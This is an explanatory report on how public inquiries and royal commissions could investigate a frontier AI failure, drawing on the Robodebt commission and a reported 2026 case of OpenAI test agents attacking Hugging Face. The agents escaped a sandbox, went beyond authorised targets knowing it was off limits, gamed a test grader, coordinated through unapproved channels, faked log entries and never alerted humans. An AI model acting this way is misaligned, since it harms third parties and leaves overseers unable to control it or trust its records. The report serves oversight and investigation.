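# Could a public inquiry investigate a major frontier AI failure?

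## What is a public inquiry, and what was it built to do?

A public inquiry is a temporary investigation that a government sets up to establish the facts of a matter of public concern and to recommend changes. It does not decide guilt or legal liability. In Australia, New Zealand and Canada the strongest form is the royal commission, which can usually summon witnesses and documents. Ireton's *Public inquiries under scrutiny* lists the Grenfell Tower fire, infected blood and the Post Office's Horizon computer system among the subjects of recent British inquiries. All three concerned events in Britain, and a British public body had a large part in each.

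A failure of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies build) would differ from the cases public inquiries were made for. The builder would be a private company, and for most countries a foreign one. Whether an inquiry would still work depends a good deal on what it can do in the cases it was made for.

Most of the rules come from two statutes. Under the UK's *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister may open an inquiry where events "have caused, or are capable of causing, public concern", or where people fear that such events may have occurred. Australia's *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel compilation, March 2026) is broader. It lets the Governor-General, acting on the government's advice, order an inquiry into anything connected with the country's "peace, order, and good government" or with any public purpose.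 Neither test requires proof of harm before an inquiry can open.

Under the British statute, an inquiry panel may not rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability, but it should not hold back findings merely because readers may infer liability from them. So a panel can find that an official knew a scheme was unlawful and hid it, but not that the official committed an offence.

### How it differs from other investigations

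People often confuse public inquiries with several other bodies that investigate disasters. Powers vary by country, so the table shows the usual British and Australian pattern. The last row is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

| Investigation | Who starts it | What it can compel | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public inquiry | A minister, or the Governor-General on the government's advice | Testimony and documents, backed by criminal penalties | Facts and recommendations |
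| Parliamentary committee | Members of the legislature | Witnesses and papers, though enforcement is often weak | A political report with recommendations |
| Coroner's inquest | A coroner, after a violent or unexplained death | Evidence about that death | Who died, when, where and how |
| Regulator's investigation | The regulator, within its own statute | Information relevant to the rules it enforces | Whether a firm broke those rules; fines or orders may follow |
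| Criminal investigation | Police or prosecutors who suspect a crime | Searches and seizures under warrant; a suspect may stay silent | Whether to bring charges; a court decides guilt |
| Permanent investigation body | The body itself, when an accident falls within its remit | Wreckage, records and testimony | Probable cause and safety recommendations |

A public inquiry has an unusually wide scope. A coroner needs a death to investigate, and a regulator needs a possible breach of a rule. An inquiry can trace a failure through a ministry, its contractors, its lawyers and the watchdogs that missed it, but it has no power to punish.

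That exchange also makes its power to compel (the legal authority to order a person or company to testify or hand over documents, backed by a penalty) easier to accept. Under the Australian Act, a witness generally cannot refuse to answer on the ground that the answer might be incriminating. Courts cannot admit the answer as evidence against that witness, except in a prosecution for an offence against the Act itself, such as lying to the commission. A witness does not have to answer if prosecutors have already charged them with the offence in question. The protection covers only natural persons, so it does not apply to what a company produces.

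### The life of an inquiry

The British statute allows a minister to set up an inquiry but never requires it, so an inquiry usually begins when political pressure outweighs the minister's reluctance to hold one. The minister appoints a chair, who sits alone or with other members. The panel as a whole must have the necessary expertise, and its members must be impartial. If they lack specialist knowledge, the minister or the chair can appoint assessors, who are experts that assist the panel without joining it.

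The terms of reference are the written instructions that fix what an inquiry may examine and, often, when it must report. In Britain the minister writes them after consulting the chair, reports them to Parliament and can later amend them. The panel can use its powers only within these terms. If they covered only a department's decision to buy an AI system, the panel might well be unable to obtain the developer's training records. The minister can also end an inquiry early, but must first consult the chair, then give reasons in a written notice and lay a copy before Parliament as soon as is practicable.

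The official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* predict that inquiry panels will first ask for evidence informally and that the vast majority of people will comply. *Disclosure to a public inquiry*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, describes two main routes for obtaining evidence. An inquiry can send a "Rule 9 request" for a witness statement and supporting documents, or it can issue a notice under section 21 of the Act, which compels the recipient to provide evidence.

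Section 21 covers testimony, documents and "any other thing" in a person's custody or control. The panel may have inspectors examine or test such things. A person has control of a thing if they possess it or have a right to possess it. Anyone who receives a notice can object that compliance is impossible or unreasonable. The chair rules on the objection and must weigh how important the information is likely to be. The panel cannot demand anything a civil court could not, which protects confidential legal advice, for example.

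Under the 2005 Act as originally passed, anyone in England and Wales who ignored a notice without reasonable excuse could be fined or jailed for up to 51 weeks. The chair can also ask the High Court to enforce the notice as if the matter had arisen in its own proceedings.

Australian commissioners have stronger powers of compulsion. Under the *Royal Commissions Act 1902*, a person who refuses a summons or a notice to produce documents without a reasonable excuse can be imprisoned for up to two years. The head of the commission can also issue a warrant for the arrest of a witness who fails to appear. Some commissions can apply to a judge for a search warrant, provided the government gave them access to that power when it created them and they have grounds to believe that somebody might hide or destroy the material if a summons arrived first. Legal privilege is less of a barrier than in Britain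 because a commissioner may inspect a disputed document and rule on the claim. Trade secrets have one old protection, under which no witness has to disclose a "secret process of manufacture".

At the hearings that follow, lawyers for the inquiry question witnesses, usually under oath, and the commission may allow lawyers for other parties to cross-examine. British chairs must take reasonable steps to let the public attend or watch the hearings and see the evidence. They can restrict access, but must consider how far secrecy might "inhibit the allaying of public concern". The Act repeats this phrase in its rules on publishing the report. It is probably the Act's plainest statement of an inquiry's purpose, which includes finding the facts in a way that people will believe.

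Before its report appears, an inquiry warns anyone it may criticise and lets them respond. Australia's Robodebt commission called these warnings "notices of potential adverse findings" and barred their publication, according to a government briefing on the freedom-of-information site Right to Know.

The final report goes to the minister, or in Australia to the Governor-General. In Britain it must set out the facts and reflect any disagreement within the panel, and it must be published in full, with limited exceptions. A chair may also deliver an interim report.

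After that, the inquiry has no control over what happens. Governments often accept recommendations, but Lord Norton told the House of Lords in April 2025 that "there is no means of ensuring that recommendations are acted on" (Civil Service World). He was speaking on a committee report that proposed a new parliamentary committee to track what governments do with recommendations, and a timescale for each inquiry (UK Parliament, *Lords committee calls for major overhaul of public inquiries*, 2024). The length of inquiries is an old complaint. Local Government Lawyer attributes the 2005 Act largely to the Bloody Sunday Inquiry, which took 12 years and cost £192 million.

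### Robodebt: the instrument at close to its best

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The law based their entitlement on what they earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services instead took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and spread it evenly across the period.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lawfully drew benefits for six months while she had no pay. Averaging treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she earned nothing, and could produce a debt she never owed. If she missed the letter or could not find payslips from five years earlier, the debt stood. Staff had previously used such mismatches only as a reason to check a file by hand, and they checked about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt was to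 cover 866,857 cases from three financial years, according to the commission's overview, which the Tasmanian Times reprinted.

The Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled it unlawful that year. In 2020 the government agreed to a class-action settlement, which InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) put at A$1.2 billion. AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* reports that about 381,000 people got back A$746 million.

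A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme on 18 August 2022, as it had promised during the election campaign. Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the commission and reported on 7 July 2023, less than eleven months later. By its own count, the commission issued 380 notices for information or documents, received over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours. The witnesses included former Cabinet ministers and two former prime ministers. Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet quoted that day.

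The documents mattered more than the testimony. Direct evidence of what had happened was so scarce that Holmes relied on emails and briefs, according to the commission's description of its report. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) shows how she used them. In 2014 a government lawyer had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A departmental analysis that year found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the figure that staff reached by hand. In January 2015, after another department had objected on legal grounds, an official removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from the draft briefing, along with the reference to needing new legislation. The version that reached a Cabinet committee in March claimed that nothing would change in how the government assessed income. Comparing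 the drafts and emails allowed Holmes to conclude that one official had set out to mislead Cabinet, and to decline to conclude the same about two others who had worked on the text.

Consequences for individuals came more slowly. Holmes put her referrals in a sealed chapter and sent parts of it to other agencies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, a permanent federal body, at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, reasoning that Holmes had already fully explored their conduct and that it could not impose sanctions itself, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reported. It later took up the cases, and its report (National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2026) appeared in March 2026, more than two and a half years after Holmes's. Two of the six had acted corruptly, according to *Australia's anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*,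 an opinion piece in On Line Opinion, and no prosecution followed.

Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making* counts 56 recommendations and reports that the government accepted all of them at least in some form, but the commission's own list has 57. One recommendation asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In mid-2024, at the time of the anti-corruption commission's refusal, IDM noted that no such body existed.

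Holmes benefited from circumstances that no statute can guarantee. She was mainly investigating the Australian state, so the government that ordered the inquiry also held the records, and it had no reason to protect its predecessor. She could summon the officials and ministers who mattered under Australian law. The scheme had ended, so nobody was altering it while she studied it, and understanding its use of averaging took only school arithmetic. The Federal Court had already settled that the scheme was unlawful, which left her free to ask who had known.

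### What would count as a major frontier AI failure

In this report, a major frontier AI failure is serious harm, or a serious loss of control, that investigators trace to a frontier model in training, testing, internal use or public use. Serious harm might mean deaths, large financial losses or damage to an essential service. Loss of control means a model acts outside the limits its operator set, in ways the operator cannot promptly stop or may not notice. This risk is most obvious with an agent, an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.

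The definition covers failures before release because a model with network access can do damage while its developer is still testing it. It also covers a loss of control that hurts nobody. The British trigger would probably cover such a case too, since it requires only that events be capable of causing public concern. The definition excludes a chatbot's ordinary mistakes. It also excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused an incident but did not, though there may be good reason to study them. The word "trace" matters because a government would often have to open its inquiry on a suspicion, while the model's part in the harm was still in dispute.

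An inquiry into a frontier AI failure would lack most of what helped Holmes. The company would hold the crucial records, including the agent logs (stored records of what an agent was told, wrote and did), and a change of government at home would not give the inquiry access to them. A government agency harmed by the agent would have its own records of the damage, but these would begin with the agent's arrival and contain little about why it came. Unless the inquiry were held in the developer's home country, the engineers and executives who could explain the rest would probably live abroad.

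The system might also still be in use when the inquiry began. Its developer might have patched, retrained or replaced it before the first hearing, while customers went on using its successor. The inquiry might have no court ruling to build on and, in some countries, the company might not have broken any clear rule. Emails could still show which employees knew of a risk and who decided to accept it, much as they did in Canberra. But they would be a poor guide to why the model acted as it did, because nobody had set out that behaviour in writing.

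## What would investigators need to examine after a frontier AI failure?

The best-documented failure of this kind so far occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No government ran the investigation. The facts come mainly from three reports, one by Hugging Face, one by OpenAI and a joint one by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. Together, they give a fair idea of what a public inquiry would have to ask for and what a company may prefer outsiders not to examine.

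### The breach of July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, could attack software. The public could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI did not intend to release the research model. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must turn that flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents in a closed environment, cut off from the internet and from one another, but they got out.

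OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the attack to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

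On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network prompted the company to investigate. The next day, staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intruder. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its records. Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking the victim for help.

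Hugging Face had traces of an attacker, and OpenAI had logs of agents misbehaving but did not know whom they had harmed. Neither company could have connected the two alone, or at least not so quickly. An inquiry that could obtain only one set of records might also have failed to connect them.

The trouble had also started well before July. OpenAI found that in May, agents in training had begun leaving each other messages without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal service, and responders found signs that agents had taken it over. The responders took the service offline and replaced it with a rebuilt version, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

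OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A commission would want to know who gave the advice on 27 June, what they had been told, and who approved the restart. Catherine Holmes asked officials much the same questions about Robodebt. Staff messages would be the natural place to look for answers, but for now the public has only OpenAI's account of them.

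### Who saw the evidence, and on whose terms

OpenAI released its 37-page report on 26 August, the same day as the 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The longer document, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the conditions of the investigation. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third, from Redwood, joined as METR's contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

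OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how their reasoning developed and whether they tried to conceal anything. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the message boards of May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure.

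OpenAI gave the researchers the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 agent logs, which included the models' "chain of thought", the working notes that a model writes before it acts. The researchers could request more data, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had encrypted it and, by its own account, cut off its own researchers' access too.

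Anyone drafting an inquiry's document requests could learn from how the researchers established that the logs were reasonably complete. By the end of their first visit they had about 285 logs, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the researchers could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the logs covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then supplied 1,196 logs, chosen by a simpler and broader search. When the researchers ran their check again, they could match 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and believed they had identified the agent behind six more.

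They discovered only from the larger set that some agents had falsified entries in their own logs. A commission that accepted the first batch in good faith from a cooperative company would have missed this.

OpenAI also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning to thirty, so the authors paraphrased others. Citing intellectual property, it cut details of how it had trained and used the main model. It also commented on emphasis and tone, and the authors made changes in response. They state that, apart from deletions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking it was not part of their task.

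METR also faced a subtler pressure because it depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their findings. A commission with the power to compel evidence would not face this pressure, because it would not need developers to invite it in.

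### What the logs showed, and how the researchers inferred motive

About 1,200 agents found the shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent sent hundreds of work assignments, and others passed tasks on to other agents.

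The events that led from a software test to an attack on another company began with faulty test questions. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from this group. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of hidden data that serves as proof of a successful attack. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without carrying out the attacks.

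The agents did not simply submit the flags. They had read the ExploitGym paper, and they wrote in their reasoning that a grader would also inspect their logs and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the test had no such inspection, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected. Hugging Face seemed to them a promising place to learn how it worked.

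Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly seeking information about the grader and were less interested in stealing answers. Part of the evidence is circumstantial, since an agent that already has the flag has little need to steal a solution. The rest comes from the agents' written reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read the logs of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every motive it could find. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, with many agents in both groups. When asked to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60 per cent and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. The researchers had no time to check the labels in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

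OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions. The METR and Redwood reading seems better supported, mostly because it accounts for agents that kept going after they had their flags. But the split rests on unchecked labels from an AI model, so a commission would be unwise to treat that reading as more than probable. If agents wanted answers, a developer could remove much of their reason to cheat by keeping the answers off the internet, but that would do little about agents that were trying to satisfy an imaginary inspector.

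It is clearer that the agents had recognized the attack was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others wrote something similar and continued. A search of all the logs found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

The reports also differ on whether the agents corrupted the record. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 logs, about 7 per cent of the total, in which an agent had faked what one of its commands did or returned. The fakes were all small and obvious trials. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both claims could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the researchers. An inquiry would have to find out whether they do, because its other conclusions from the logs would depend on the answer.

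### What each type of evidence can prove

METR had already proposed questions for such investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* divides them into two areas, the event and its root cause. The questions about the event cover which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. Those about the root cause include whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would deal with it. Investigators would need more than one type of record to answer all of these questions.

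| Evidence | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | What an agent was told, what it wrote and did, and in what order | May have gaps or faked entries, and can be too long for people to read |
| Model version and weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds) | Which model acted, and how often it behaves that way in new tests | Of little use to investigators who cannot run the model |
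| Training and evaluation settings | What the developer rewarded, which safeguards were off and what the agent could reach | Establish the conditions for a failure more easily than its cause |
| Monitoring alerts | When the company could first have known | Do not prove that anyone understood them |
| Staff messages | Who knew of a risk and who accepted it | Say little about why the model acted as it did |
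| Victims' server records | What reached the victim and what it did there, independently of the developer | Begin only when the agent arrives |

The METR and Redwood review covered most of the first area. The public has OpenAI's own findings on the second. OpenAI reviewed the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that cheating became more common as training went on. In one case, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this led them to do the same through channels it had never approved.

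This account of the cause is plausible and not especially flattering to OpenAI, but the outside researchers had agreed not to examine this part of the story. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate its key findings, but as an adviser assisting its lawyers. An inquiry would need the training records themselves, including the tasks, the rewards and a sample of what the model did at each stage.

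Even if a company hands over all its logs, investigators would need to check them for gaps and unreliable times. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026) summarises advice to federal agencies from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which warns that a log can be useless in a real investigation if it arrives late, lacks key details, has unreliable timestamps or survives only as a summary. The logs in the Hugging Face case had two of these faults. Many lacked some of an agent's activity, and none included the times of individual actions. The researchers had to estimate those times from moments when an agent had checked the clock, and they tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

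Custody of the evidence was also a problem. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had enough control over the system that held it to delete or edit messages fairly easily. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that any agent made a material change, but they could not rule it out. Responding to an incident can also destroy evidence. OpenAI sensibly contained this one by wiping and reinstalling compromised machines and rebuilding whole systems, but later investigators must rely on whatever staff copied first.

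Victims' records are valuable because neither the agent nor its developer writes them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues that investigators should treat an agent's account of its own conduct as a claim and test it against the logs of the systems it touched. He has a commercial interest in this argument, but the faked entries at OpenAI support it. Victims' records can also support a developer's account. OpenAI had said that its models were not acting with malicious intent, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

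But a victim has to know it was harmed before it thinks to save evidence. The same opinion piece cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which went undetected for 72 days. CISA's baseline for US federal agencies is to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. A police force or small firm that keeps logs for less time could lose its part of the evidence before anyone opened an inquiry.

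### Why a rerun would not settle the matter

An AI agent's failure is harder to reproduce than an engineering failure, where investigators can often put the same part under the same load and see whether it breaks again. A report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a workshop it held in May 2026 lists this difficulty among the main forensic problems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. AI systems may give different outputs under similar conditions. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and over a task of many thousands of steps, one different choice near the start can lead the agent to do something entirely different.

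The Hugging Face attack depended on far more than one model's choices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time. One of them set up the main message board, others happened to find it, and one later came across working credentials for Hugging Face. The outside systems have changed, and nobody could responsibly run the agents against them again. A rerun that produced no attack would not cast doubt on the logs, and even if an attack did occur, the agents might have taken a different route.

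Reruns are better at measuring how often a model tends to behave in a certain way. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT service. If that result holds up, it is important evidence about the risk to ordinary users. But OpenAI made the measurement itself, and outsiders would need the weights to repeat it on the model that led the attack. OpenAI has kept those weights in restricted storage. An inquiry would need the right to run them in a sealed environment, because it could learn very little from a copy that nobody may run.

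A model's written reasoning often helps explain why it acted as it did. For example, it revealed the agents' fixation on an imaginary grader. But the model generates this text, and it may leave out some of what influenced the next action. The researchers found almost no reasoning about hiding from humans, which is mildly reassuring, but the agents could still have had that tendency and seldom written about it where the search would find it.

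OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, according to Wijk and colleagues, which should make the models less likely to disguise it. If a company rewarded models for harmless-looking reasoning, that reasoning might become less reliable as evidence while the behaviour stayed the same. An inquiry should therefore ask how the developer treated the reasoning in training before deciding how much weight to give it.

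The notes are also cryptic and need interpreting. Because there was so much to read, the researchers left most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The researchers caught this error but expect that they missed others.

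### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the NSA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train and test highly capable agents. Under the guidance, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit their task or keep them under human oversight. The guidance also covers near misses in which the risk of a control incident was reasonably foreseeable or imminent. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates in the AI system itself.

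The Hugging Face breach clearly fits the definition. The events of late June probably would too, since agents had by then taken control of an internal service. If OpenAI had been following the guidance, it might have treated those weeks as a separate incident.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance asks developers to preserve model weights and training, testing and deployment environments "to the extent needed to investigate". The guidance also asks developers to confirm that logging and monitoring work before they restart agents, to share information on control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible. Preservation is the most useful of these requests for an inquiry, because a commission cannot obtain what a company has already deleted. But the practices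 are voluntary, and the company being investigated decides how much the investigation needs.

Common standards for logs are still some way off. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study how logging should change to support AI investigations, and that the work could lead to new advice on recording where data came from and on forensic evidence. Until common standards exist, an inquiry into two developers might receive records it could not easily compare.

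The definition of a control incident leaves out hijacked agents, a gap that matters for anyone writing terms of reference. An action counts as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an outsider hijacks an agent by planting hidden commands in a web page, the agent's actions count as instructed, so the event is not a control incident, however much damage it causes.

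Honest mistakes by testers may also fall outside it. The Mitiga co-founder lists US State Department forms among the things that developers' agents reached during training and tests. He also says that Anthropic's test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, while the models had been told that they were in an offline simulation. Testers with the same misunderstanding might tell an agent to complete and submit visa applications on a real government website that they believe is a mock-up. Officials would then receive a batch of applications from people who do not exist.

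The agent did what its operator told it to do, so this is probably not a control incident, although the operator could argue that contact with a real government office broke an implicit rule. To decide where the fault lay, investigators would need the agent's instructions, the network settings, the messages between the developer and its testing partner, and the government's record of what it received. The agent's log would help show whether it saw signs that the site was real and continued anyway. If a minister copied the federal definition into an inquiry's terms of reference, the panel might have no authority to request any of this evidence.

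## Can an inquiry compel a foreign AI company to give evidence?

A commission in London or Canberra can threaten a local company with prosecution if it withholds records. Its power over a company in San Francisco depends on what it can reach in its own country. The legal problem is different for a person who stays abroad, a document on a foreign server, a local subsidiary and a visitor with a laptop.

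### What British and Australian law can reach

| Target | UK public inquiry | Australian royal commission | Penalty it could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who stays abroad | Can send a notice, with no means of enforcing it | Can take testimony there by arrangement with the other country | None, unless the person later visits |
| A document that a foreign company holds abroad | Probably out of reach | Probably out of reach | None, unless the company has local assets |
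| A local subsidiary | Must produce what it possesses or has a right to possess | Must produce what it can, unless it has a reasonable excuse | A modest fine, or in Britain a contempt ruling |
| A visitor, or a document in the country | Must comply with a notice; no search power | Must obey a summons; arrest and sometimes search are possible | Prison: up to 51 weeks in Britain, two years in Australia |

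Section 21 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* allows an inquiry's chair to send a notice requiring evidence to "a person" and contains no rule about where that person must be. But English courts presume that Parliament legislates only for the United Kingdom unless a statute shows otherwise. Someone in the United States could not be extradited for ignoring a notice, because the offence carries at most 51 weeks in prison and the treaty between Britain and the United States covers only offences that carry a year or more.

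Australian commissioners have an express power to take evidence overseas, but it depends on the other government. The *Royal Commissions Act 1902* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel compilation) allows a commission to swear in a witness in another country if Australia has made arrangements with that country and its laws permit it. The Act also covers a commissioner who is separately authorised under foreign law to investigate much the same matters. The Australian inquiry can use what the commissioner learns that way, subject to the other country's conditions. Neither provision forces anyone in California to give evidence, and both would need the cooperation of US authorities, who might not want a foreign commission questioning the staff of a leading AI company.

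The nearest British ruling on documents is from 2021. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud, was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company, and wanted documents that the parent company held in the United States. It arranged a meeting with KBR's officers in London and handed one of them a notice there. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the office had no power to demand a foreign company's overseas documents in this way. The court was interpreting a different statute, but section 21 gives no clearer sign that Parliament meant to reach foreign companies. An inquiry might have a stronger case against an AI developer that sells directly to British users, because KBR's parent did no business of its own in Britain.

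The inquiry could instead serve the notice on the developer's local subsidiary. This works for material the subsidiary holds, such as contracts with government departments or its own staff's messages about an incident. It probably doesn't work for agent logs on the parent's servers. The British test is whether the recipient possesses the documents or has a right to possess them, and in 1980 the House of Lords held that documents are not within a company's power merely because another company in the same group has them. An engineer at a London subsidiary might be able to open the logs, but she would not have a legal right to take them. The chair could still call her as a witness and ask what she had seen in them.

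Britain is better placed than most countries to compel evidence because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If an inquiry investigated one of the company's models, many of the relevant people would be within its jurisdiction, although some of the records might belong to the company's American parent.

A magistrates' court could fine a British subsidiary at most £1,000 for ignoring a notice. The High Court is a more serious threat, since it can treat defiance of its own order as contempt, impose an unlimited fine and seize local assets. The Australian Act sets prison terms, which a company cannot serve, but under the general rules on federal crimes a court could instead fine the company roughly A$200,000. Withholding the same thing at a later hearing would count as a separate offence. American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so a fine on the parent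 could be collected only from its local assets.

An inquiry has much stronger powers once a person or document enters the country. An executive who ignores a summons while visiting Sydney risks arrest. A commission with search powers could even seek a warrant before she lands, because the Australian Act lets a judge issue one for material that may be on any premises, vehicle or aircraft within the next 24 hours. The commission can apply by telephone in urgent cases, but it would still need the usual grounds to fear concealment. The warrant would cover a laptop and the files on it, but it is much less certain that it would cover files the laptop could download from California.

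British inquiries cannot search premises, but they can threaten people within their jurisdiction with jail for withholding evidence. The law firm Kingsley Napley describes how Johnny Mercer, then a British minister, risked jail by refusing to name his sources to an inquiry into the conduct of British forces in Afghanistan.

In November 2018, a British parliamentary committee obtained internal Facebook documents from the founder of a small American software company, Six4Three, while he was in London on business. Six4Three had obtained the documents through a lawsuit in California, where a judge had sealed them. A parliamentary officer took an order for the documents to the founder's hotel, and he handed them over after officials warned him that he risked a fine or imprisonment. The committee published about 250 pages the following month. It used Parliament's own power rather than an inquiry's,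 and it was lucky that the founder was in London. An AI company's lawyers would presumably take this episode into account when planning an executive's travel.

### Asking an American court

If a commission cannot obtain evidence from abroad itself, it can ask a foreign court to collect it. The traditional method is a letter of request, in which a court in one country asks a court in another to take evidence on its behalf. Britain, Australia and the United States have joined the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which sets out a procedure for these requests. But the Convention covers requests from judicial authorities in civil or commercial matters, for evidence to use in judicial proceedings. A public inquiry does not fit these terms well, even when a judge leads it, because it has no case to decide.

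Criminal legal assistance treaties are poorly suited to inquiries for a similar reason. They oblige each government to gather evidence for the other's criminal investigations and prosecutions. An inquiry does not prosecute anyone, and there may be no crime to investigate if an AI agent caused the harm without anyone intending it. If police do have a case, they can request evidence and may be able to share it with an inquiry, but these treaties often require the sending country's consent before the evidence is used for another purpose.

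That leaves a US statute, section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code. It allows a federal court to order a person in its district to testify or produce documents "for use in a proceeding in a foreign or international tribunal". The tribunal or any "interested person" can apply directly to the court, without a treaty. Congress has widened this kind of help over time. The New York City Bar Association's *1782 Report* (2023) describes an 1863 law that let courts assist only with foreign lawsuits over money or property.

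Suppose an Australian royal commission is investigating an attack on a hospital's computers by a San Francisco company's AI agents, and it asks the federal court in San Francisco for the agents' logs. The company is clearly in the court's district and the logs are clearly documents, so the request's success would depend on whether a royal commission is a "tribunal".

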